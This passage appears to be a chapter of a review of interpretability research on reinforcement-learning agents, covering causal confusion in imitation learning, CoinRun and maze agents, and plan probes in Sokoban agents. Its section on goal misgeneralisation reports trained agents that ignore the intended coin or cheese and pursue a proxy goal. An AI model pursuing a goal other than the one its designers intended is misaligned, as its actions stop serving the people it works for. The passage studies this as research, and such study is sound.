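Imitation learning trains an agent on recordings of an expert. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action from the observation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that giving the network more information can make it play worse.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" introduces the problem with the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driver's actions well, because the light stays on for as long as the driver keeps braking. When the network drives the car itself, it fails, because the light comes on only after braking has started.

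For the Atari version, they printed the expert's previous action as a number in the corner of the screen in Pong, Enduro and the driving game UpNDown. They trained imitators with the same network design on the same demonstrations, with and without the number. Imitators with the number needed many more demonstrations to play equally well, or never did. In Pong, the imitator with the number had lower error on recordings it had not trained on but scored fewer points when it played.

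Suppose, for example, that the expert repeats its previous action on 90 per cent of steps. An imitator that copies the number showing the previous action will be right 90 per cent of the time. Another imitator watches the ball and is right 85 per cent of the time, and most of its mistakes don't matter. The first imitator is more accurate on the recordings. But when it plays for itself, the number shows its own last action, so if it starts with "stay", it stays for the whole game.

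De Haan and colleagues describe the problem with a causal graph. Write $X_1^t, \dots, X_n^t$ for the separate features of the observation at step $t$, such as the ball's height and the printed number, and $A^t$ for the expert's action. The previous step is $Z^t = (X^{t-1}, A^{t-1})$. The graph has arrows from $Z^t$ to all the features, but only some features have an arrow to $A^t$:

$$Z^t \rightarrow X_i^t \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad X_i^t \rightarrow A^t \ \text{ only for the true causes}.$$

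The printed number, which shows the previous action, does not affect the expert's current action. It predicts that action because both depend on the previous step, which affects the expert's choice through the ball and paddles. Changing the number would change the imitator's play but not the expert's, so a correct explanation must include the number for the imitator and omit it for the expert.

Recordings alone may not reveal which features cause the expert's actions. De Haan and colleagues demonstrated this on MountainCar, a simple task in which a car must climb a hill. They measured how many bits of information each feature carries about the expert's action, first by itself and then with the previous step known.

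| Feature | By itself | Given the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| First true cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second true cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action | 0.654 | 0.027 |

The previous action alone is more informative than one of the true causes. Accounting for the previous step doesn't help, because in this task the previous step determines the current state, so the true causes add nothing. The last entry should be exactly zero, since the previous action is part of the previous step, so the 0.027 must be estimation error. That error is larger than the values for the two true causes. A Granger test would fail here for the same reason it could not separate the tracker from the replayer in deterministic Pong.

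The problem may also arise without a printed number. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Dequan Wang and others on driving in the video game GTA V. An imitator that also received the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that did not (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989; lower is better). But when it drove, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4). Copying would produce this pattern, although the experiment did not isolate which part of the history made the driving worse.

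### Searching for the right graph

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train for all the possible graphs at once and choose among them by experiment. A graph is a list $G$ of ones and zeros, with a one for each feature that counts as a cause. A single network learns to predict the expert's action from

$$f([X \odot G,\ G]),$$

where $X \odot G$ sets the excluded features to zero. Each training example comes with a random $G$, so the same network can later act on any chosen set of features.

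Atari screens must first be split into features, here by a variational autoencoder. This network compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them, and its training encourages each number to describe a different aspect of the picture. These numbers are the features, 30 for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. Thirty features allow about a billion graphs, too many to try individually.

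In the trial-run version, the network plays whole games with different graphs, and a linear regression estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the score. Later trials favour graphs with higher estimates. With this method, the imitator did as well on Pong and UpNDown as one that used the same compressed images but had never seen the number. The method also helped on Enduro, but less.

The expert-query method selects the situations where the graphs disagree most about what to do, queries the expert there and favours graphs that match the answers. It worked on MountainCar and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, but not on Atari. De Haan and colleagues think agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for the score. The same was true with Qian and colleagues' copied agents.

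To inspect the graph they found for Pong, they randomized the features it excluded and reconstructed the image. The ball and both paddles stayed in place, but the printed number changed or became unreadable. This is good evidence that the search had found the planted cue.

The same search would probably not remove the opponent's paddle. In ordinary Pong, that paddle tracks the ball whoever is playing, so an agent that relies on it keeps winning and the search has no reason to exclude it. The printed number predicts well only while the expert is playing, so the copier's score drops as soon as it takes over. Trial runs can therefore expose a cue whose usefulness depends on the player's behaviour, but exposing one that the game itself keeps reliable requires changing the game.

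### Later remedies

Later methods are designed to avoid the trial runs or the queries. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes from the start that the previous action is the misleading cue, so its method needs only recordings. It works with imitators that receive a history of observations, from which they can infer the previous action without a number printed on the screen.

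*Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020) repeated the printed-action test on 20 Atari games. Adding the previous action lowered scores by an average of 47.8 per cent for ordinary behavioural cloning and 34.0 per cent for imitators trained with recordings of where people looked.

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park et al., 2021) proposes a remedy called OREO. A separate network encodes the image, and OREO groups the parts that are encoded in the same way, which often belong to one object. It then hides whole groups at random while the imitator learns. Because a printed number is sometimes hidden, the imitator has to learn to use the rest of the screen as well. OREO can improve the imitator, but it doesn't explain it, because it doesn't determine which object was misleading.

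Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, try to identify the misleading features. They vary the expert's starting state and use the results to decide which features to mask. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never masks a feature that influences the expert. The method needs no expert queries, rewards or causal graph. However, they tested it on two simple control tasks, CartPole and Reacher, where separating the features is much easier than on an Atari screen.

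### Would a saliency map have exposed the shortcuts?

In Pong, the maps that Delfosse and colleagues drew for their PPO and DQN agents did not reveal the shortcut of relying on the opponent's paddle. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a sensible player. Blüml and colleagues likewise argue that such maps can't reveal this shortcut.

The maps may be accurate. If the agent uses the opponent's paddle to locate the ball, the paddle should be bright. But a good player also has reason to look at the opponent, to send the ball where it can't reach. A map shows that the paddle affects the output, but not which of these ways the agent uses it. A dark ball would have suggested that the agent was relying on the paddle to locate it, but the ball was bright too.

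The printed number would probably have been easy to spot. Blurring it should change the output of an agent that copies its previous action, and the number, like the hint pixels that Greydanus and colleagues added, has no proper role in the game. An observer would still need to know that the number shows the previous action.

An imitator's habit of copying the previous move is much harder to see without the number showing that move. De Haan and colleagues' Atari imitators received two successive frames, so even those without the number could infer the previous move from how their own paddle had shifted. A map of an imitator that copied this move would highlight its paddle, which looks reasonable. A recurrent imitator could keep the previous action in its memory vector, which a map of the current frame can't show.

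A planted cue therefore makes a clearer test than the unmodified game. The experimenter knows what the cue contains and which step it came from, and can change it without changing anything else. In ordinary Pong, changing the evidence of the last move means moving the paddle in one of the frames, which also changes how far it appears to be from the ball. With a printed number, the experimenter can pause the game with the ball above the paddle and show the network the same screen with the number for "up" and then the number for "down" as the previous action. The agent's move will change if it copies the previous action, but not if it follows the ball. Because the network has seen both numbers in training, the result is also less open to the objection that the image was unfamiliar. Like the hint pixels, though, the number is still on the screen when the agent acts, so this doesn't test memory.

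## Generated levels: CoinRun and the maze

A Pong agent can rely on the opponent's paddle because every game is much like the last. Procgen, a set of 16 games, gives the agent different levels to play. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues designed it because they suspected many agents were memorising particular routes instead of learning a skill (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019).

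### How Procgen makes its levels

A random seed determines a level's layout, its artwork, and where and when objects appear, so researchers can train an agent on some seeds and test it on others. Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels, or 200 in an easier version, and testing on the full range of levels. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses the 200-level version, training on seeds 0 to 199.

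Within a Procgen level, the same actions always lead to the same outcome. This kind of determinism makes open-loop play possible in Atari, but a sequence of moves that clears one Procgen level will usually fail on the next.

Cobbe and colleagues showed how much the variety of levels matters by removing it. They had agents play a fixed series of levels and return to the first after every failure, roughly as in Atari games. In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. But tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

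Even a few hundred levels don't rule out memorisation. Agents trained on small sets did much better on those levels than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. An agent could, for example, use the screen mainly to recognise each training level by its background, then recall a route for it.

### A single frame with the speed drawn on it

In CoinRun, one of the 16 games, a character starts at the left end of a level and must reach a coin at the right end while avoiding saws, enemies and chasms. Hilton and colleagues trained an agent on the game for about 2 billion steps with PPO. They gave the agent no memory and only one 64 by 64 pixel image at a time so that they wouldn't have to visualise several frames at once.

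Normally, as in Pong, a single image doesn't show how fast things are moving. But the version of CoinRun they used, which predates Procgen, paints two small squares in the top left corner. The shade of one square shows the character's horizontal speed, from black for full speed left to white for full speed right, and the other shows vertical speed in the same way. Enemies have white trails, which presumably help the network tell whether an enemy is moving left or right.

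The agent therefore never has to infer motion by comparing observations, and any explanation of its moves that refers to an older frame or a stored memory is wrong. An experimenter could repaint the squares and see whether the agent jumps differently, but this would test whether it reads its speed from the squares, not whether it uses past observations.

Procgen's own version of CoinRun leaves the squares out, which Cobbe and colleagues say makes the game significantly harder. Researchers can still switch them on, as *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (2025) does to train an agent, so readers may want to check which version a study used. Even without the squares, Procgen is not a test of memory, since Cobbe and colleagues found that frame stacking made little difference and that agents without memory did about as well as recurrent ones.

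Memory would still have helped in some of the CoinRun agent's rare failures. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a saw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent moved too far to the right and could not avoid the saw when it reappeared. Hilton and colleagues attribute this failure to the agent's lack of memory. A pixel intervention could check part of this explanation by drawing the saw in front of the enemy instead of behind it. If the agent then avoids the saw, it made the original mistake because the saw was hidden.

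### Finding features and removing them

To find out which objects the network detects, Hilton and colleagues scored the activations in a hidden layer, the third of five convolutional layers, instead of the pixels. The scores measure each activation's contribution to the value estimate, which in CoinRun is roughly the probability of reaching the coin. If $A(x)$ stands for the layer's activations on image $x$ and $F$ for the rest of the computation, the value estimate is $V(x) = F(A(x))$. The scores are

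$$\left(\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\,d\alpha\right) \odot A(x),$$

and they add up to $V(x) - F(0)$. This is integrated gradients, the technique that Danesh and colleagues applied to pairs of Atari screens.

The integral gives credit to an activation even when increasing it further no longer changes the output. Suppose the output equals the activation up to 1 and then stays at 1, and the activation is now 4. The ordinary gradient at 4 is zero, so the activation would get no credit. Along the path from 0 to 4, the gradient is 1 for the first quarter and 0 for the rest, so it averages 0.25. Multiplying that average by 4 gives 1, which is the activation's full contribution.

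The layer has 32 channels, each a grid of activations covering the whole image. Hilton and colleagues reduced the channels to a few features with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of numbers as a sum of a few patterns without negative entries. They named each feature after what appeared in the patches of screen where it was most active, such as "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin" or "enemy moving left".

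A name like this is only a guess about what the network does with the feature, so they tested two of the names by editing the network. If the list of numbers $v$ describes a feature's direction across the channels, multiplying the next layer's weights by

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

removes everything in that direction and leaves the rest unchanged. They then ran each edited agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused it to fail.

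| Agent | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with saws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Both edits worked, and they did so on the agent's behaviour, although the features came from an analysis of its value estimate.

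Removing the left-moving enemy feature also raised failures due to right-moving enemies from 12 levels to 97, although Hilton and colleagues report no statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. They note that enemies can change direction, so some of these enemies may have been moving left when the agent needed to react.

The saw edit was incomplete, as the last row of the table shows. When saws were invisible but still deadly, they caused the agent to fail on 32.2 per cent of levels. The edit produced only about 39 per cent of the increase in failures caused by making saws invisible, and repeated editing could not produce more than about 50 per cent without damaging other abilities, so the network must have other ways of detecting a saw.

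### Do varied levels make features clearer?

Hilton and colleagues found clear features mainly in one layer, the third, and only after training on many levels. They therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, training is varied enough at that level. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the clear features detect objects. The game has few visual patterns and simple rules of movement, and the layers before and after the third were hard to interpret.

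To test the hypothesis, they trained two agents on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged independently, without being told the number of levels, how many of eight features in each agent made sense. Averaged over both agents and both researchers, the results were:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
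| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

All the agents completed more than 99 per cent of their training levels, so the difference in what they had learned showed only on new levels. The trend is strong, but the ratings are noisy. For one of the 100-level agents, one researcher accepted 52.5 per cent of the features and the other 8.75 per cent. The researchers could also partly guess from the value graphs how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis highly unproven.

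The ratings also measure plausibility more than fidelity. A feature counted as interpretable if it consistently focused on the same objects and its effect on the value estimate made sense. Background scenery, for instance, should have no effect. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly towards the end of each level and the features focused on irrelevant background objects. Hilton and colleagues inferred that the agent had memorised how many steps were left. If they are right, a map that highlights the background is accurate, and it looks implausible because the agent learned something odd.

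Network depth matters as well as variety. Of the researchers' design changes, using 5 convolutional layers instead of 12 made the biggest difference, because it concentrated the object features in a single layer. They also tried to add visual variety with randomly generated artwork, but this did not make artificial images designed to activate particular neurons any clearer.

The experiment is still a good reason to check how many levels an agent trained on. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares saliency maps of five CoinRun agents that each played only ten levels. These maps may reflect how an agent recognises those ten levels more than how it plays CoinRun in general.

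### Moving the coin

Generating more levels doesn't help when the generator always puts two features in the same place. Every CoinRun level ends with a coin and a long wall, and Hilton and colleagues suspected that this explained some strange scores. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same result on every training level.

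In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents without memory or frame stacking on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place at the end, then tested them with the coin in a random reachable spot. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues something other than the intended goal.

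An agent that runs past a coin often picks it up by accident, so the success rate needs a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports a repeat of the test in which a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A baseline agent, included to measure accidental pickups, got it in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that the standard agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava better.

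Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level could find them throughout the level. But in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept heading for the top right corner unless the cheese could appear in quite a large region during training.

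The CoinRun agents also provide unusually direct evidence that value estimates can be misleading explanations of actions. Langosco and colleagues compared the estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. The value estimate suggested that the agent was trying to reach the wall, but its actions fit "keep moving right" better. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has since examined the actor and critic of Procgen agents separately.

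Gradient maps of the same value estimate gave a much less clear answer than comparing images with and without the coin. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that, from the maps alone, the coin might still have mattered somewhat.

One of their two other tests bears on claims about expected events. The agent has to collect keys and use them to open chests, and it earns a reward only for opening a chest. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so "it fetched the key in order to open a chest" would have seemed a natural explanation. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It seems to have pursued keys whether or not it had any use for them.

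The other test separated colour from shape. Agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time (n = 102).

### Redirecting the maze agent from inside

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the internals of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the two, it went to the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. Using three distances to predict the choice, such as how far the cheese was from the point of choice, raised the accuracy to 82.4 per cent.

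A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. By inspecting them, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. To test whether the agent used these channels, they replaced the activations in them with those from a different maze. The most likely action at the point of choice changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent's choice mostly through the position of the cheese, though they carry some other information too.

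They also changed a single activation in one of the channels to 5.5, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they took the probabilities of the $n$ actions on the direct route to a target and calculated their geometric mean:

$$\Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Bigr)^{1/n}.$$

In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the mean probability per step of following the route to the target, averaged over all targets, was 0.647 with the single-activation edit and 0.695 with the edit to all 11 channels. These figures are per step, so they are not success rates for whole routes. On a ten-step route, a mean of 0.647 gives a probability of $0.647^{10}$, or about 1.3 per cent, of following the route without a detour or pause. A mean of 0.695 gives about 2.6 per cent.

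Moving the actual cheese redirected the agent better than any of the edits did, so Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has other ways of finding the cheese. As with Hilton and colleagues' invisible saws, changing the game showed how much of the mechanism the analysis had missed, but not what the missing part was. Nobody has an independent account of either network to check the findings against, which is also true of the Atari agents.

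Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representing a goal. A more cautious description is that they represent the cheese's current location. In another experiment, the researchers calculated how the activations differed between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, and it often acted as if it couldn't see any. Adding the difference had no effect, although one might expect strengthening a goal to make the agent pursue it more.

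The experiments change an internal representation while the screen stays the same, as a test of an expected event requires, but the representation they change is of an object already on the screen. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of a Sokoban agent, also notes that work of this kind identifies what a network represents without analysing the algorithm it has learned.

### Shared channels in a game with several targets

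A later master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, summarised in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, suggests the maze result may not extend to games with more than one target. It studied Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent needs a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to reach a gem. The network had five convolutional layers, like Hilton and colleagues', and was trained on unlimited levels.

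The thesis found that the objects shared channels, rather than each having its own, and that the average activation of these channels depended on which object was the target. In a maze without locks, where the agent could go straight to any object, it still took the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it take the green key first 94 per cent of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first, but only 52 per cent of the time.

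The researchers saw the pattern when they followed the activations through whole games. In one game, a channel's average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8 as the agent collected the objects. Strongly negative regions marked the parts of the maze it still had to visit. Setting such regions to zero made the agent avoid them, and in the test maze it went to the one remaining region every time. This result is stronger evidence than the effect of adding a constant to the whole layer, because zero is within the channels' normal range, while shifting the whole layer may redirect the agent through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

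This network has no memory, so a channel that changes steadily during a game cannot be a memory of what the agent has done, though it could easily be mistaken for one. The network must compute the agent's progress anew from each image, which shows the remaining objects and, in Heist, the keys the agent is carrying.

Some Procgen games have versions that require memory. Cobbe and colleagues say there are six but list seven, including CoinRun, Maze and Heist. In the memory version of Maze, the agent sees only a small area around itself, so it might see the cheese across a wall and then lose sight of it while going around. If a recurrent agent still reached the cheese, the memory-swapping test suggested for Flickering Pong could show whether it was acting on a memory of where the cheese was.

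## Sokoban and evidence of plans many moves ahead

Mini and colleagues edited their maze agent's representation of cheese that was already on the screen. Work on agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban has come closer to editing the representation of a future event.

### A push that can't be undone

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets one at a time and cannot pull them. The studies below use levels with four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing one off and earns 10 for finishing the level. It also loses a small amount for each step.

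In Sokoban, the right first move can depend on where the agent will need to walk much later. Suppose there is a target at the entrance to a corridor, with a box next to the target, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a point immediately but blocks the only way to the second box, so the agent can no longer finish. If the agent moves the first box aside instead, it might finish 30 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.97, the 10 points for finishing are worth $10 \times 0.97^{30} \approx 4.0$ points at the first move, which is more than the one point for the immediate push.

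Most Atari games are less suitable than Sokoban for testing claims about later consequences, because a network can learn that certain familiar screens are bad without representing what comes next. The Sokoban agents trained on 900,000 different levels and then played new ones, so memorised routes were of little use. Later events are also easy to define in Sokoban, because a statement like "the next box to leave this square will go left" is either true or false by the end of the level. Still, solving a new level doesn't prove that the agent looked ahead, because the network might have learned to recognise corridors that it shouldn't block.

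### An agent that plays better after waiting

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether an agent could learn to plan without a model it could use to simulate the game. Their Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) is a recurrent network whose memory is a grid matching the board, with a list of numbers for each square. Each update combines a square's numbers with those of its neighbours. The main version has three layers and runs through them three times, called ticks, before every move.

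The DRC agent solved 99 per cent of ordinary test levels. A large ResNet, which has no memory between moves, solved 96 per cent, so a high score is poor evidence of a stored plan. A better test was to make the DRC agent do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board stayed the same, yet performance on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5 per cent. A recurrent agent without the grid layout did not improve.

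The agent must therefore have used the extra computation for something, but Guez and colleagues looked for evidence of planning only in its behaviour, not inside the network.

### Reading future moves from the memory

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in a DRC agent trained on Sokoban. The agent received one of seven codes for each square, such as wall, box or empty target, instead of a picture. It solved 97.3 per cent of unseen levels.

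The researchers suspected that the agent stored its plan square by square, so they gave each square two labels: the direction in which the agent will next enter the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. A label is "never" if the agent doesn't do that again. Because the labels depend on what the agent does later, researchers can fill them in only after the level ends.

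They then trained linear probes to predict the labels. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input while the network itself stays fixed. If $g$ is the list of 32 numbers at one square in one layer, the probe computes

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

for each label $k$ and picks the label with the highest result. Such a probe has only 160 adjustable numbers, too few to solve the puzzle by itself. As a baseline, Bush and colleagues trained similar probes on the coded board.

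They scored the probes with F1, which is high only if a probe finds most of the squares that have a given label and is usually right when it predicts that label. Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be highly accurate overall and still miss every planned move. Averaging the F1 scores for the five labels avoids this problem:

| What the probe predicts | Squares it reads | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Coded board |
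|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's direction | One | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's direction | 3 by 3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box's direction | One | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box's direction | 3 by 3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Including the neighbouring squares doubles the baseline but adds less than 0.1 to the scores for the agent's memory. Most of the information about a square's future is therefore stored at that square. The scores also rose during training, so the grid layout alone can't account for them.

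### A plan that changes before the first move

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from tick to tick, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once, until they met. Computer scientists call this kind of procedure bidirectional search.

In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box. Within the first two steps, the arrows changed to a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, the arrows led two boxes to the same target before one route changed. When the experimenters added a wall during a game, the arrows changed to a route around it.

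These are selected examples from levels built by hand. To measure the effect more broadly, Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, or 15 ticks, at the start of 1,000 levels. The probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate as it waited. The board had not changed, so the improvement came from the network's own computation.

### Making the agent follow a different plan

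The probes show that information about future moves is present in the network. To find out whether the agent uses it, Bush and colleagues changed it. They took the list of numbers $w_k$ that a probe uses to detect a label and added it to the memory at a chosen square:

$$g' = g + w_k.$$

The experimenters built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Without edits, the agent chose the short route. The experimenters added "never" to the squares on the short route at every step, and added the appropriate direction at the start of the long route until the agent took it. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

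| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the agent uses the information. It is weaker evidence that the information concerns events far ahead, because the repeated "never" edits could turn the agent away only once it gets near them. Without those edits, the success rate fell, especially for the agent's own route.

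Levels with the blocked-corridor problem are a better test. Bush and colleagues built 200 of them, and the agent solved none without waiting but most after waiting. In one experiment, they edited only the target square at the corridor entrance, adding the label for the agent entering that square on its way into the corridor. In the second layer, this edit usually got the agent to move the box out of the way and solve the level. Editing the box's own direction in that layer worked no better than a random edit.

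This experiment comes close to the test needed to support a claim that an agent acts on an event it expects. The experimenters changed the agent's representation of a later event without changing the board, and the agent switched to an earlier action that suited that event. The main remaining doubt is that the edited square was next to the box, so the edit might have affected the push through the connections between neighbouring squares, without involving a plan for the whole route.

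### Information that is present but hardly used

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied another DRC agent with almost the same labels. They tested it on hard levels from a standard collection, since they considered Bush and colleagues' handmade levels too simple. Their edits were also more precise. If $p$ is the probe's list of numbers for a label and $h$ is the network's activity, they used

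$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\max(0,\ \alpha - p\cdot h),$$

which raises the probe's output for that label to a chosen value $\alpha$ with the smallest possible change to the activity. They then counted how often the agent's next action changed accordingly.

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box's direction | 0.864 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
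| Agent's direction | 0.723 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 0.742 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 0.543 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

In the best-case column, an edit counts as successful if at least one alternative direction works. Taufeeque and colleagues added this measure because the agent seemed not to follow edits that would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end.

The probe for the next box to move was fairly accurate, but editing the representation it detected rarely changed the agent's behaviour. A researcher could easily have concluded from the probe scores alone that the agent chooses a box and then acts on that choice.

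The two groups agree that a DRC agent represents where it will push boxes and that this representation affects its actions. The box probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance. The groups' results for the agent's own route look contradictory, with success rates above 90 per cent in one study and 7.1 per cent in the other. A later study of Taufeeque and colleagues' network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, suggests an explanation. Information about the agent's route matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and Bush and colleagues tested it in levels where the agent had to walk some distance first.

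### Pixels and coded tiles

Taufeeque and colleagues' agent received an image with just one pixel per square. Walls were black, boxes brown and targets pink, so each colour was in effect a code for a type of tile. The agent in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* had the same input. Guez and colleagues used images with 8 by 8 pixels per square.

So nobody examined the internals of the only agent here that had to recognise objects from drawn images. The evidence of plans comes from agents that received the contents of each square almost ready-made, so it shows what such a network can do once it knows where everything is. It does not show whether an agent that must first find the boxes in a complicated picture would plan in the same way.

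### From probes to the network's own parts

The 2025 study of this network found that probes were often unnecessary. The agent's memory has 96 channels, each a grid covering the board. The researchers identified 59 of them as path channels. High activity at a square in a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right.

Editing the box channels directly worked 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for the earlier box probe. For the agent's own movements, direct editing worked 53.2 per cent of the time and the probe 20.7 per cent. The researchers conclude that probes find a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because they also pick up channels that merely correlate with the plan. The results for the agent's movements support this, but the margins of error for boxes overlap, so the box probe may have been nearly as good as direct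 editing.

They also tested whether the agent relies on a plan it made earlier. They erased what some channels had carried over from the previous step, then let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3 per cent. The agent therefore depends on its stored plan. But this memory holds the results of earlier computation, and everything the agent needs to know about the level is still on the board, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an agent can remember something that has disappeared.

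The path channels also helped with a disagreement about search. Taufeeque and colleagues had tentatively concluded that the agent does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value, because they found no such values in the network. The later study found connections that extend routes forward from boxes and backward from targets, as Bush and colleagues had described. Obstacles produce negative activity that spreads back along a route and removes it. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. Both routes stayed active when the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression.

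The network tends to select shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, so it can do this without calculating their length. Because this account comes from the network's weights, it also applies to levels that nobody has recorded, unlike the finite-state machines extracted from Atari agents. The researchers used the account to predict that stronger extension connections would support longer routes. After they multiplied those weights by 1.4, an agent trained on 10 by 10 boards solved a 40 by 40 level.

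### Walking in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their agent sometimes walked in a loop at the start of a level without touching a box. Each step lowered the agent's reward, so this looked like a mistake. They suspected the loops gave the network time to improve its plan.

Making the agent wait six steps before its first move removed about three quarters of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of waiting steps, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. They also trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, and these agents replaced many of their looping steps with waiting.

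The explanation "it walked in a circle to gain time" is well supported as an account of what the loops do and why training preserved them. These experiments don't test the further claim that the network represents its need for more time and starts a loop for that reason.

### Who chose the concepts?

A probe can detect only the concepts researchers train it to detect, so one objection is that Bush and colleagues found plans in terms of squares and directions because they chose those concepts. The agent might instead use another concept that is usually correlated with the ones they chose.

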